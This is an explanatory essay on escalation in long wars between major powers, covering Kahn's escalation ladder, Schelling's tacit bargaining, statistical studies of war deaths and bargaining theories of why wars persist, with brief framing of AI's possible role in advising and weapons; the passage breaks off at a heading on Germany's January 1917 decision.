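# Escalation in Long Wars Between Major Powers, and What Advanced AI Changes

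## What escalation and protracted war are

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A protracted war is one that lasts much longer than its leaders expected when they entered it. Major powers, also called great powers, are states able to fight on a large scale outside their own region. Protracted wars between them have often escalated. Most of the governments that went to war in 1914 expected a short campaign. By 1917 both sides were using poison gas, and Germany's submarine campaign had helped bring the United States into the war.

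The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz argued early in the nineteenth century that war, in theory, pushes each side to its maximum effort. Systematic study of escalation began in the Cold War, when American strategists asked whether a limited fight with the Soviet Union could stay limited once both countries had nuclear weapons. No two major powers have ever fought a long direct war while both had nuclear weapons, so the evidence comes from older wars, wars that involved only one major power, and games and simulations.

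### What counts as escalation

A war escalates when it crosses a threshold, a line that the belligerents treat as separating one kind of war from a worse one. Another thousand bombs on the same kind of target may add violence without crossing one. The American firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did more damage than any later air raid, including Hiroshima, yet leaders in both countries took the atomic bomb as the start of a new phase. American submarines went from sinking very little Japanese shipping to wrecking Japan's economy without any single step that looked like a change in the terms of the war.

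Thresholds are subjective, so the two sides can disagree about where they lie. In 1995, during NATO's bombing of the Bosnian Serb army, NATO planners used cruise missiles against one air-defence target because the missiles suited the job. But Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this as a major escalation.

A cruder measure uses death counts. The escalation factor is one year's battle deaths divided by the previous year's, so 2 means deaths doubled and 0.5 means they halved. It makes dozens of wars comparable, but it counts only battle deaths, so a first nuclear explosion over empty sea would not change it.

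### Direction and cause

Vertical escalation means using more destructive weapons or attacking more sensitive targets, as when Germany introduced poison gas on the Western Front. Horizontal escalation means spreading a war to new places, domains or participants, as when Germany invaded neutral Norway in 1940. Many acts are both, such as the American air raid on Tokyo in 1942, which reached a new place and a far more sensitive target. Expanded war aims, such as a new demand for unconditional surrender, can matter as much as any weapon but fit neither category well.

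Williams, MacKenzie and Tiedens (2025), in *Project Atom 2025*, a study of possible conflict between the United States and China, add a "temporal" direction, meaning how risks change as a conflict goes from acute to protracted. The point is good, but the label is a little misleading, because a war does not become wider or more violent merely by continuing. Time is better understood as a pressure that can move a war in the other two directions.

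Escalation also differs by cause:

- **Deliberate escalation** is a step that a government takes knowing that it crosses a line. Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War aimed to strangle the British war economy. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war sooner than Berlin had reckoned.
- **Inadvertent escalation** is a deliberate act that crosses a line the actor did not know the opponent had drawn. In 1950 United Nations forces drove deep into North Korea after Washington had considered, and dismissed, the chance that China would intervene. China did. Historians long placed its line at the Yalu, the border river, but Chinese records point to the 38th parallel, much further south. Beijing had tried to give warning, too subtly, and did not realise that the Americans had missed it.
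- **Accidental escalation** comes from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

Different causes of escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter a government that is considering deliberate escalation, but not one that doesn't realize its actions would provoke it. Its adversary has to explain which actions would do so, and that can mean revealing a weakness. In the 1980s, an American scholar warned that conventional NATO attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines might make Moscow fear a disarming nuclear strike. No Soviet leader could have said this, because it would have meant admitting that Soviet nuclear forces were vulnerable. The danger grows with entanglement, the sharing of bases, missiles,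 sensors or communications by conventional and nuclear forces, because an attack on one then also damages the other.

Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues in *Wars are not accidents* that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. American policymakers did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a spy plane during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and Iran's drone and missile attack on Israel in April 2024 did not set off a full-scale war at the time. Both crises stopped short of war, though, while China's entry into Korea and the bombs on London came during wars, when restraint had already broken down.

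### Kahn's ladder

The best-known picture of escalation is a ladder. Herman Kahn, a physicist who turned from weapons design to strategy, worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. His *On Escalation* (1965) set out 44 rungs between a minor dispute and the end of civilisation, in seven groups separated by six thresholds. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* (2022) reproduces the full ladder.

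| Rungs | Group | Examples | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force, mobilisation | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war (12), "barely nuclear" war (15) | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary |
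| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | Demonstration strikes on the enemy's homeland | Central war |
| 32–38 | Military central wars | Large strikes on the enemy's forces | City targeting |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | Destruction of cities, ending in "spasm" war | None |

Kahn placed "barely nuclear" war below the no-nuclear-use threshold because he thought both sides might agree to treat it as an accident.

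Kahn described escalation as a competition in risk-taking. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, he reasons that either side could usually win a limited fight by committing more to it, provided the other did not match the increase. Fear of the other's reaction therefore restrains each side more than the drawbacks of the step itself. A side with a marked advantage on part of the escalation ladder has what he called escalation dominance, and its opponent must either accept defeat or climb to a worse level. Kahn thought the line between using and not using nuclear weapons was the clearest in any war, but that two or three uses would badly weaken it. He expected control to fail more often at the second or third use than at the first. The first use might well involve a nonstrategic nuclear weapon, which is meant for use on or near the battlefield rather than against the enemy's homeland.

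The ladder is an odd fit for the study of long wars because it gives large conventional war only one rung. Four years of fighting and millions of deaths could all take place on rung 12. Above rung 15, the historian Lawrence Freedman counts in Prospect almost thirty ways of using nuclear weapons. Georgetown Security Studies Review matched the first eight months of the war in Ukraine to the lower rungs and judged that the framework held up. Kahn did warn against using the ladder as a rigid template, but the framework is hard to disprove if analysts can skip and reorder rungs.

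The main weakness of the ladder image is that the two sides may not see the same rungs. Kahn knew this, and drew up a hypothetical Soviet ladder that differed from the American one. Kevin Tebbit, once the senior civil servant at Britain's Ministry of Defence, told Prospect that the concept was flawed because it assumed the opponent shared one's own rationality. A ladder with one set of rungs also hides how inadvertent escalation works. One government may believe it has taken a single step and left plenty of room above, but if its enemy sees a leap to the edge of nuclear war, that room is gone, whatever the first government intended.

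### Schelling on limits and shared risk

Thomas Schelling, an economist and a colleague of Kahn's at RAND, approached the subject through bargaining. He began with puzzles in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). In one, two people must divide $100 without speaking, and they get nothing if their claims add up to more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 asked for $50. In another, two commanders who cannot talk must each send troops to a line on a map that shows a river. Each wants as much land as possible, but neither wants a clash. Most players on each side drew the line exactly along the river, while the 15 who ignored it produced 14 different lines. The river worked as a boundary because each player could see that the other would notice it, even though nothing made it fair.

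Schelling argued that enemies who cannot negotiate openly find limits in the same way, through what he called tacit bargaining. It favours limits based on differences of kind over those based on differences of degree. The belligerents of the Second World War kept to "no gas" because the rule is simple. "Some gas" would have raised questions of how much, where and against whom. In Korea the distinction between atomic and other weapons held, and the coastline and the river on the northern border helped to mark the area of fighting. A cap on the size of atomic bombs would have been much harder to keep. A limit based on a difference of kind may survive even if it favours one side or inconveniences both. Either side may prefer a limited defeat to breaking the limit, because nobody can be sure of finding a new one in time.

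Schelling's theory gives a better idea of where to look for a limit, but he did not say that limits of this kind are likely to hold. His games were informal, with a few dozen players, and he found the two facts about gas and Korea more persuasive than anything in the puzzles. He also saw that a government might refuse to discuss limits in advance because an enemy who doubts that a war can be contained may decide not to risk one.

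His other idea concerns threats that nobody would carry out on purpose. If nuclear war would destroy both sides, neither can credibly threaten to start one deliberately. But a leader can take steps that make disaster somewhat more likely, through panic, a false alarm or a garbled message, and leave the rest to chance. Schelling pictured the adversaries roped together on a curved slope that steepens towards a chasm. Each step down raises the risk for both by an amount that neither knows, and the side that takes it hopes the other will back away first. The slope differs from a ladder, where a climber chooses every rung, because the adversaries can slip without meaning to.

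In a simple model, the risk of disaster grows with the length of a war. If each month carried an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* months would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 30 per cent over three years. Real risks are not constant, and leaders may learn to manage them or grow careless, so the calculation illustrates the concern but does not estimate the actual risk.

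Both ideas bear on intrawar deterrence, deterring an enemy from particular further steps while already fighting it. This is harder than deterrence in peacetime. The threat has to leave the enemy something to lose, and the enemy has to believe that if it respects a line, the other side will too. *Over the Brink* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, examines this problem in a hypothetical long war over Taiwan.

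### How long is a protracted war?

Analysts do not agree on how long a war must last to count as protracted. CNAS's *Rolling the Iron Dice* (2023) judges length against leaders' expectations and sets no minimum. It also requires the war to pass through at least one cycle of exhaustion and recovery. Exhaustion means the weapons for large offensives have run out, and recovery requires enough freedom from attack to rebuild. Bloody battles can therefore make a war protracted sooner than cautious ones. CNAS's *Protracted Great-Power War* (2020) instead sets the threshold at 18 months.

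Others define protracted war by its character or leave open when it begins. Rehman, in a book on protracted great-power war, expects a war of attrition that draws on all dimensions of national power. Williams and colleagues speak of days, months and years but don't say where "acute" ends. They cite an analysis in which China's shipyards start to give it an advantage after only a few weeks, so for some purposes a long war begins that early.

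Which wars count as protracted depends on the definition. A war that leaders expected to win in a week but are still fighting after six months is protracted by the test of expectations but not by the 18-month rule. A war that both sides planned to fight for three years, and did, is protracted only by the 18-month rule. That rule is much easier to apply to past wars, because leaders disagree among themselves about how long a war will take and say things in public that they don't believe. But the broken expectation is probably what matters for escalation, because a government whose plan has failed has to settle, carry on as before, or try something new. Settling may be impossible if there is a commitment problem, where a deal that both sides would prefer to war fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it.

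CNAS observed in the 2020 study that, because of nuclear weapons, a war between great powers can now become protracted only if political constraints hold back vertical escalation. If such a war reaches its second or third year, the most important limit has held so far. This is some evidence of restraint, but it doesn't guarantee that the restraint will last.

### The kinds of AI involved, and three questions

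Three kinds of AI matter here. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or proposes actions for a human, who makes the decision. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A language model is an AI system trained on text that can analyse, advise and, as an agent, act. Governments might use one to analyse intelligence or to advise them in a crisis. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and this automation bias can weaken human control even when a human makes the final decision.

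Three questions follow. The first is whether a war becomes more dangerous as it goes on, or whether long wars simply leave more time for escalation. The second is how wars escalate to worse weapons and spread to other states. The third is what changes when AI helps to find targets, fires some of the weapons and advises the people who decide whether to stop fighting.

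## What the record of past wars says about length and escalation

A long war usually kills more people than a short one, but the higher death toll doesn't show that the war escalated. A war with a steady 5,000 battle deaths a year kills 20,000 people in four years. If deaths instead double each year, from 5,000 in the first year to 40,000 in the fourth, the total is 75,000. A war that starts with 40,000 deaths a year and halves each year has the same total, even though it became less intense throughout. Researchers therefore need yearly figures to find out whether wars escalate as they go on, and those figures are scarce.

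### Deaths year by year

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) used estimates of annual battle deaths from 1946 to 2008. For each year a war continued, they calculated an escalation factor, the next year's deaths divided by that year's. Civil wars supplied 1,415 factors. Interstate wars supplied only 97, from the 18 of 22 wars that lasted long enough. These numbers come from the preprint; *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026.

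The most common factor was 1, meaning no change, which made up 44 per cent of the civil-war factors. The true share is probably lower, because the annual figures for many wars are a multi-year total divided equally among the years. The distribution was nearly symmetric around 1, so deaths were about as likely to grow tenfold as to shrink tenfold. It was also heavy-tailed, with extreme changes far more common than a bell curve would predict. In any given year, a war had about a 10 per cent chance of roughly doubling in intensity and a 1 per cent chance of growing tenfold or more.

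A war's expected death toll rises even if its intensity is as likely to shrink as to grow by the same factor. If a war with 10,000 deaths a year is equally likely to grow or shrink tenfold, the next year brings either 100,000 deaths or 1,000, an average of 50,500. A few wars can therefore become enormous even if wars in general have no tendency to escalate.

The link between a war's length and its total deaths looks weak at first. Across 264 civil wars and 95 interstate wars, Clauset and colleagues found that length accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in total deaths, measured on a logarithmic scale (r² = 0.15). By 2008, 25 years of fighting between the Ethiopian government and the Oromo Liberation Front had killed about 650 people. The Chinese civil war killed more than a million in its last four years.

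That figure is a poor guide to wars between major powers because it mixes long, small civil wars with short, bloody interstate ones. For interstate wars alone, r² was 0.45, and few were long and small or short and very large. The study's conclusion that large wars are not unusually long therefore fits interstate wars less well than the whole set. But an r² of 0.45 is not evidence of escalation, since a war of constant intensity also kills more people the longer it lasts.

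Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to subside, and the tendency was stronger the deadlier they were. Interstate wars showed no such pattern. Their average factor stayed close to 1 however many people were dying, so a very large interstate war was about as likely to grow further as to shrink. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a civil war may be limited by the population of a single country and the resources of rebel groups, whereas states can tax, conscript and bring in allies.

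### How far the interstate result can be trusted

The researchers had only 97 factors from interstate wars, too few for a separate model, so they adapted their civil-war model. For each simulated war, they drew a length from the interstate record and a first-year death toll from the civil wars, which they multiplied by 20 because interstate wars start larger. They then multiplied each year's deaths by a factor drawn at random from the civil-war data to get the next year's, and compared the totals with those of 95 real interstate wars between 1823 and 2003.

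Simulations without escalation produced too few large wars. Applying one escalation factor a year came close to the historical record but gave slightly too few of the very largest wars, while applying escalation twice a year matched the record closely. When the researchers gave interstate wars the longer durations typical of civil wars, the totals came out larger than in the historical record. This suggests that past interstate wars would have killed more people had they not usually been short.

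The model shows that escalation of this kind could have produced the large wars of the past two centuries, but it is weaker evidence that escalation did produce them. The civil and interstate factors did not differ significantly, but there were so few interstate ones that the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. Several versions of the model also fit the data about equally well. The yearly data start in 1946, so they leave out both world wars, and they include no long direct war between two nuclear-armed major powers.

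### Three claims about time

People who say that long wars are dangerous may mean that the risk of disaster is the same every year but adds up, which is called exposure. They may instead mean that each year is more dangerous than the last, perhaps because leaders grow desperate or weapons run short. The risk could also fall over time as the warring powers learn each other's limits. The table compares these three possibilities, using figures invented for illustration.

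| Claim | Chance of disaster in each of years 1 to 5 | Chance over all five years | Chance in year 5 if the first four pass safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 4.9% | 1% |
| Rising risk | 1%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% | 14.2% | 5% |
| Falling risk | 5%, 4%, 3%, 2%, 1% | 14.2% | 1% |

Rising and falling risk give the same total here, so we can't distinguish them just by counting how many five-year wars ended in disaster. The difference matters a great deal to a government in the fifth year of a war. If risk rises over time, ending the war a year early avoids the most dangerous year. If it falls, the worst danger has already passed, and the effort to prevent disaster should have gone into the opening months.

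The results for interstate wars best fit the exposure explanation, in which longer wars are more likely to escalate because they have more chances to, even if the risk doesn't rise from year to year. For example, if a war has a 10 per cent chance of roughly doubling in intensity from each year to the next, and these chances are independent, a five-year war has about a 34 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

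Clauset and colleagues tested whether interstate wars that are already intense become more so, not whether wars intensify as they age. Their evidence on age comes from civil wars, in which deaths typically rose 25% from the first year to the second, then fell 15% from the second to the third. Part of the early rise may come from counting deaths by calendar year, because a war that starts in October has only three months of deaths in its first year. The pattern is evidence against steady escalation in civil wars, but it covers only the first three years.

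### Why long wars are not a fair sample

Long wars may differ from short ones in ways that their length did not cause. In an interview, *When Everyone Loses* (2025), the political scientist David Lake says that wars caused by hidden information tend to end fairly quickly, because fighting reveals each side's strength and plans. The ground fighting in the 1991 Gulf War lasted about a hundred hours. Wars with a commitment problem are harder to end. If wars in their third year are unusually violent, the reason may be the kind of dispute that started them rather than the two years of fighting.

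The same problem affects evidence on how wars end. In one of the models that Clauset and colleagues fitted to civil wars, the chance that a war would end in a given year fell from roughly 43 per cent in the early years to about 9 per cent from the fifth year on. The overall rate can fall sharply even if fighting makes no war harder to stop, because the wars that are easiest to end tend to finish first. If 50 out of 100 wars have a 60 per cent chance of ending each year and the other 50 have a 10 per cent chance, 35 wars end in the first year. By the start of the fourth year about 40 are left, nearly all from the second group, and only 14 per cent of those 40 end that year.

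Escalation can also affect how long a war lasts. A war may last because both sides keep it small enough to sustain, as may have happened in the Oromo conflict. Or it may end because it escalated, when one side collapses or the violence frightens both into a settlement. In either case, the wars that last would look calm, and a real danger from long fighting could go unnoticed. The yearly factors also omit the end of any war that stops straight after its worst year, because there is no following year to compare.

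Disputes with very high stakes may make wars both long and violent, which would exaggerate the effect of time, while wars that last because they are small would hide it. A better test would compare similar wars that differed in length for reasons unrelated to their intensity. Such cases are hard to find, and there may be none between major powers.

### What battle deaths leave out

A war can have very high battle deaths without crossing the nuclear threshold. The Korean War was very deadly but stayed non-nuclear, although it came dangerously close to nuclear use, according to historical work reviewed by Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel in *After the Hemoclysm*.

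Battle death counts also don't show how a war grew. Deaths can double because the belligerents started using deadlier weapons or because another state joined, and the escalation factor is 2 either way. Annual totals also don't show changes within the year. If a government crossed a serious threshold in March and pulled back by May, the total for the year might barely change.

Past wars include almost no cases of nuclear escalation. The only use of nuclear weapons in war came in the sixth year of the Second World War, but the United States had only just built them, so the timing is little evidence about the effect of a long war.

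### Richardson's law and the largest wars

Records of total deaths per war go back much further than records of yearly deaths, and they include the world wars. The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found in these records that new wars began at random, with the same chance every year, and that their sizes followed a power law. Under this law, now called Richardson's law, the probability that a war kills x people is proportional to x^−α.

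*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) retested both claims on the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. Both held up, though the power law applied only to wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. Clauset estimated its exponent, α, at 1.53. At that value, about 30 per cent of the wars that exceed any given size go on to exceed ten times that size, whether they start from 10,000 deaths or a million. The median war killed 7,900 combatants, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

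Richardson's law describes the distribution of wars' final sizes. It does not show that any war escalated, because the sizes could follow the same law if every war had begun at its final intensity. Escalation is a possible explanation, though, since repeated random escalation reproduced the historical distribution in the simulations described above.

The law is also central to a dispute over whether large wars have become rarer. Clauset counted a war as large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter. Ten such wars began between 1914 and 1939, or about one every 2.7 years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Many scholars call this lull the "long peace" and see it as a real change in how states behave.

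To see whether luck could explain the long peace, Clauset simulated histories in which the underlying pattern of wars had not changed. He kept the actual starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the record. In 62 per cent of these histories, a lull occurred that was at least as long and as peaceful as the real one. He estimated that the long peace would have to last about another hundred years to be strong statistical evidence of change. If the pattern has not changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within a century is about 43 per cent.

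According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, also found that the chance of a small war becoming a huge one had not changed in two centuries. He calculated that a war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming as devastating to its combatants as the First World War. He thinks small wars become huge because leaders do not like to lose, so they make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable at the time. This explanation is plausible, but figures on the final size of wars cannot test it because they do not record what leaders decided or when.

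Spagat and colleagues argue that Clauset and Braumoeller used the wrong data. Both relied on the Correlates of War list, which includes older wars only if Britain or France recognised the belligerents as states. It therefore has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. Spagat and colleagues instead used Project Mars, a list of 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011 that has no such rule. If wars had continued to begin at their pre-1950 rate, there would have been about 82 new ones between 1951 and 2011. The list has 49, and the probability of so few by chance is below 1 in 10,000. Spagat and colleagues connect the change to the Korean War, after which the United States, the Soviet Union and China managed their rivalry with more restraint.

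Other statisticians place a change around 1950, even with the older data. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) found shifts at about 1910 and 1950, with or without adjusting for world population. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) also found 1950 to be the most likely date, though Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that it could have been 1945 or the end of the Vietnam War. A review from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, accepts Braumoeller's finding that the rate at which conflicts start has not steadily declined since 1816, but calls his argument that the distribution of war sizes has not changed "weak and confused".

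Part of the disagreement is about whether to divide war deaths by world population. The result is something close to an average person's risk of dying in battle, and on that measure the decline is much clearer. Clauset objects that world population has grown so fast that almost any series divided by it will fall. He points out that doubling Canada's population would not double the violence of a war in Yemen. For estimating how far a war between major powers might grow, the raw number of deaths seems more useful, because there is little evidence that wars get bigger in proportion to world population.

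Smaller wars have probably become less frequent, but there have been too few wars on the scale of a long fight between major powers to tell whether those have too. Among wars with more than about 4,200 killed, Spagat and colleagues had less than an even chance of detecting a 30 per cent slowdown. Over more than two centuries, Project Mars records only 14 wars with more than 100,000 killed, four of them after 1950.

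Recent years are less reassuring. PRIO counted eight interstate conflicts in 2025, twice as many as the year before and the most since 1946. Many of these were small. Of all 65 conflicts involving states that year, including civil wars, Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) classed only 13 as wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths. But the war between Russia and Ukraine, a long war directly involving one major power, killed about 77,700 people on the Russian side and 14,000 on the Ukrainian side in 2025, according to WNYC's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*. Spagat and colleagues had calculated that four wars in the top quarter by size within twenty years of 2011 would be enough to erase the statistical evidence of decline in that range. They thought the war in Ukraine was almost certainly one such war.

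## Why major powers fight on and raise the stakes

Longer wars have more chances to escalate, so the risk of escalation depends heavily on why governments do not end them sooner. Most explanations start from the bargaining theory of war. Fighting destroys lives and property, which leaves the two sides with less to divide. They could have agreed at the start to whatever division the war produces and kept what the fighting destroyed. The central puzzle, as Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) framed it, is why states keep fighting wars even though wars are costly.

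### Why most wars should end early

Suppose, using invented figures, that two states dispute a prize worth 1. State A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would inflict losses worth 0.1 on each side. War is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to its rival, B. Both would do better under any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize. The width of this range, 0.2, equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so a war with greater losses leaves more room for a deal.

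One reason governments may still fight is hidden information. Each government knows more than its enemy does about its own army and resolve, and has a motive to exaggerate both. A government making an offer therefore has to guess what its enemy will accept. The enemy will probably accept a generous offer, but such an offer may give away more than necessary. Powell (2006) explains in *War as a Commitment Problem* that the best offer usually carries some risk of refusal, and so of war.

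As Lake observed, fighting tends to solve this problem. Suppose a general thinks it equally likely that the enemy wins 70 per cent of battles or only 30 per cent. After three straight defeats, he should be about 93 per cent sure that he faces the stronger enemy. In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, Slantchev (2003) modelled how states learn in this way from negotiating offers as well as battles. In his account, fighting stops being useful once states have nothing more to learn from it, which can happen well before either side believes it is beaten.

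Most wars between states end fairly soon. Powell cites a count of 78 such wars from 1816 to 1985, which lasted about 15 months on average. Thirteen lasted at least three years, including six that lasted at least five, and these long wars were among the most destructive.

Hidden information explains long wars poorly. Powell points to research on civil wars, where rebels and governments usually understand each other's strength after a few years but keep fighting. Major powers may stay uncertain for longer, since they build new armies and weapons during a war, and past battles become less useful for predicting later ones. But learning more about an enemy can also make war more likely, as it did for Britain. In 1938 a senior British official still thought that Hitler might stop after absorbing Austria and the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia. When Germany occupied the rest of the country,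 London grew increasingly sure that no concession it could accept would satisfy him.

### A rival that will be stronger later

The commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side is hiding anything. Suppose the prize and costs are the same, but A's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 now to 0.3 later.

| | Value of war to A | Value of war to B |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |
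| Later | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 |

Once B is stronger, it can get 0.6 by fighting, so it will concede at most 0.4. A can get 0.5 by fighting now, so it fights. A permanent deal that gave A 0.55 and B 0.45 would be better for both, since B can expect only 0.3 from war today. B would be willing to promise this, but A knows that B would later do better by breaking the promise, and no court or police force could make B keep it.

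This result assumes that B cannot make up the difference today. If B could permanently give A something worth more than 0.1 now, and still concede 0.4 later, A would do better to accept. In this example, A fights if its chance of winning will drop by more than the two sides' combined costs. The drop is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2. If the war cost each side 0.2, the combined costs would be 0.4 and A would wait.

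Powell's version of the problem suggests why a payment today may be too small. In his model the prize yields benefits in every period, and the most B can hand over at once is everything the prize yields in a single period. Let Δ be the rise in B's chance of winning and *d* the share of the benefits that war would destroy. If both sides care enough about the future, one period's benefits hardly matter, and A is sure to attack if

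Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

For a shift of 0.3, this holds when war would destroy less than about 23 per cent of the prize.

The same reasoning applies in the middle of a war, because a ceasefire gives both sides time to rearm. A government that expects its enemy to recover faster has a reason to keep fighting even when both are exhausted. The enemy could gain that advantage from a new ally, a mobilised economy or a rapidly improving military technology such as AI. This prospect also gives the government a reason to expand its war aims, even if it has not become more ambitious. If it cannot trust the enemy to keep a deal, a government that began fighting over a province may try to make the enemy unable to break one, by disarming it, occupying it or overthrowing its leaders.

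Sometimes the disputed territory is itself a source of power. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights, which Israel took from Syria in 1967. In the mathematical model, if power shifts smoothly as land changes hands, the weaker side keeps conceding and no war follows, even though each concession weakens it before the next demand. Bargaining breaks down when the next piece of land contains something like a mountain pass, so that control of it changes the military balance suddenly and by a fairly large amount. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, control of that land must change the chance of winning by about 25 percentage points.

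Keeping the peace can also be expensive. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but that paying for this indefinitely might drive the country to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might then require starting the war at the best moment. He never started one, but a government deep in a war may reason similarly about a truce it would have to guard for decades.

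A settlement is also harder to reach when one side holds the prize while the fighting lasts. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd 2020) gives the example of the Tamil Tigers, who ran a state with courts and a bank for more than two decades before losing their war in Sri Lanka. In the paper's model, an impatient side may fight to keep what it holds even if it will probably lose, while a patient and stronger enemy fights because it expects to win in the end. Neither will offer what the other demands. This happens only if the two sides differ in patience and the war is neither very short nor endless. An army occupying a neighbour's land may be in this position, but the model is hard to test on real wars because leaders' patience is difficult to measure.

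None of these models explains well how wars end. If a state keeps fighting because it distrusts what its rival might do in the future, it should stop only when it has crushed that rival, yet many wars end with both states intact. Outside guarantees, demilitarised zones and exhaustion must help end these wars.

### Leaders who gamble

A state may also fight on because its leaders have more to lose from peace than the country does. Powell sketches a case in which a ruling faction is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it settles. The faction may then prefer a large share of what remains after the war to a small share of the larger amount that peace would have preserved.

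The political scientists George Downs and David Rocke called the extreme case "gambling for resurrection". A losing leader might face a choice between accepting a modest defeat and trying something drastic, with a 20 per cent chance of victory and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If victory is worth +20 to the country, modest defeat −20 and disaster −60, the gamble is worth 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−60) = −44 on average, compared with −20 for settling. But if the leader will lose office after any defeat, settling gives no chance of political survival and the gamble gives 20 per cent. Such a leader will also choose riskier ways of fighting, because a cautious offensive that only limits the damage would not keep them in office. If the leader had a 50 per cent chance of staying in office after a modest defeat, settling would be better for the leader as well as the country.

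In a 2000 book, Hein Goemans used this logic to predict which governments would gamble. An elected leader who loses a war can expect to lose office, but probably not his life or liberty. A harsh dictator can often suppress the anger that follows a small defeat. The leaders in most danger run regimes in between, which shut many people out of power but cannot fully repress them. Goemans found that in wars since the early nineteenth century, leaders of these mixed regimes tended to lose power and be exiled, imprisoned or killed, whether the defeat was small or large. Wars also tended to last longer when a mixed regime was losing. His main case was Germany in the First World War, whose rulers did not lower their demands as their prospects worsened and feared a revolution if the war ended without gains.

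Other scholars read the evidence differently. Dan Reiter attributes Germany's demands mainly to the commitment problem, arguing that its leaders wanted control of Belgium because they did not expect a peace without it to last. Sarah Croco puts more weight on a leader's personal responsibility for the war than on regime type. A leader who took the country to war can expect blame for losing it, while a successor can settle more safely. The end of the Korean War fits her view. Talks began in 1951, but the armistice came in July 1953, six months after Eisenhower took office and four months after Stalin died.

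The statistical evidence is also limited because few mixed regimes have lost long wars, and some of their leaders may have been punished partly because they fought on for so long. The incentive is plausible, but it is much less clear how often it decides whether a war continues.

### Growing aims, allies and fatalism

War aims often grow with losses, although in theory past losses should not change what a government will accept, because no peace terms can undo them. One reason is that the government has to justify the losses, and it is hard to argue that a return to the pre-war border was worth a million deaths. Another is that heavy losses can convince a government that its enemy is more dangerous than it had thought, so it demands more before it feels safe making peace. Both motives lead to the same demands, and historians often cannot tell them apart.

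Allies add demands of their own. In September 1914 Britain, France and Russia promised one another not to make a separate peace. The next year Britain and France promised Constantinople to Russia, and all three promised Austrian territory to Italy in return for joining the war. These promises helped the Allies to fight, but each ruled out a possible settlement. When the Austrian emperor secretly explored a compromise in 1917, Italy's claims were among the obstacles.

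Leaders may also stop believing that they have a choice. The political scientist Dominic Tierney argued in 2024 that fatalism protects them from guilt. People tend to take credit for good results and blame bad ones on circumstances, so leaders are likely to be most fatalistic when a disaster they helped cause is close. He expects the effect to be strongest in autocrats, who have few colleagues to share the blame and few critics to correct them.

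Tierney compared Germany with Britain in 1914 and Japan with the United States in 1941. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, first tried to contain the crisis but later described a fate beyond human power. The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, was still proposing conferences when war was close. In 1941 Japan's war minister, Hideki Tojo, likened going to war to jumping with eyes closed from a temple veranda into a ravine. When a report found that Japan's war production was a tenth of America's, the army ordered all copies destroyed without disputing the finding.

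These leaders were fatalistic about whether to go to war, but a government can treat that question as closed and still work hard and cleverly on how to fight. Admiral Yamamoto opposed war with the United States, and once war seemed certain, he left its success to heaven. But he and his staff studied a British attack on the Italian fleet and fitted torpedoes with wooden fins so that they would run in the shallow water of Pearl Harbor.

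Germany and Japan were autocracies, but they also did the most to start these wars, so either fact could explain their leaders' fatalism. Tierney's cases are also about how wars begin, and he offers only a brief example of fatalism during a war. As losses in Ukraine grew, Russian officials sounded more fatalistic and compared the war to an earthquake that nobody could usefully oppose. If the mechanism does work during wars, it should get stronger over time, because the outcome gets worse and leaders become more responsible for it.

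### Germany's decision of January 1917

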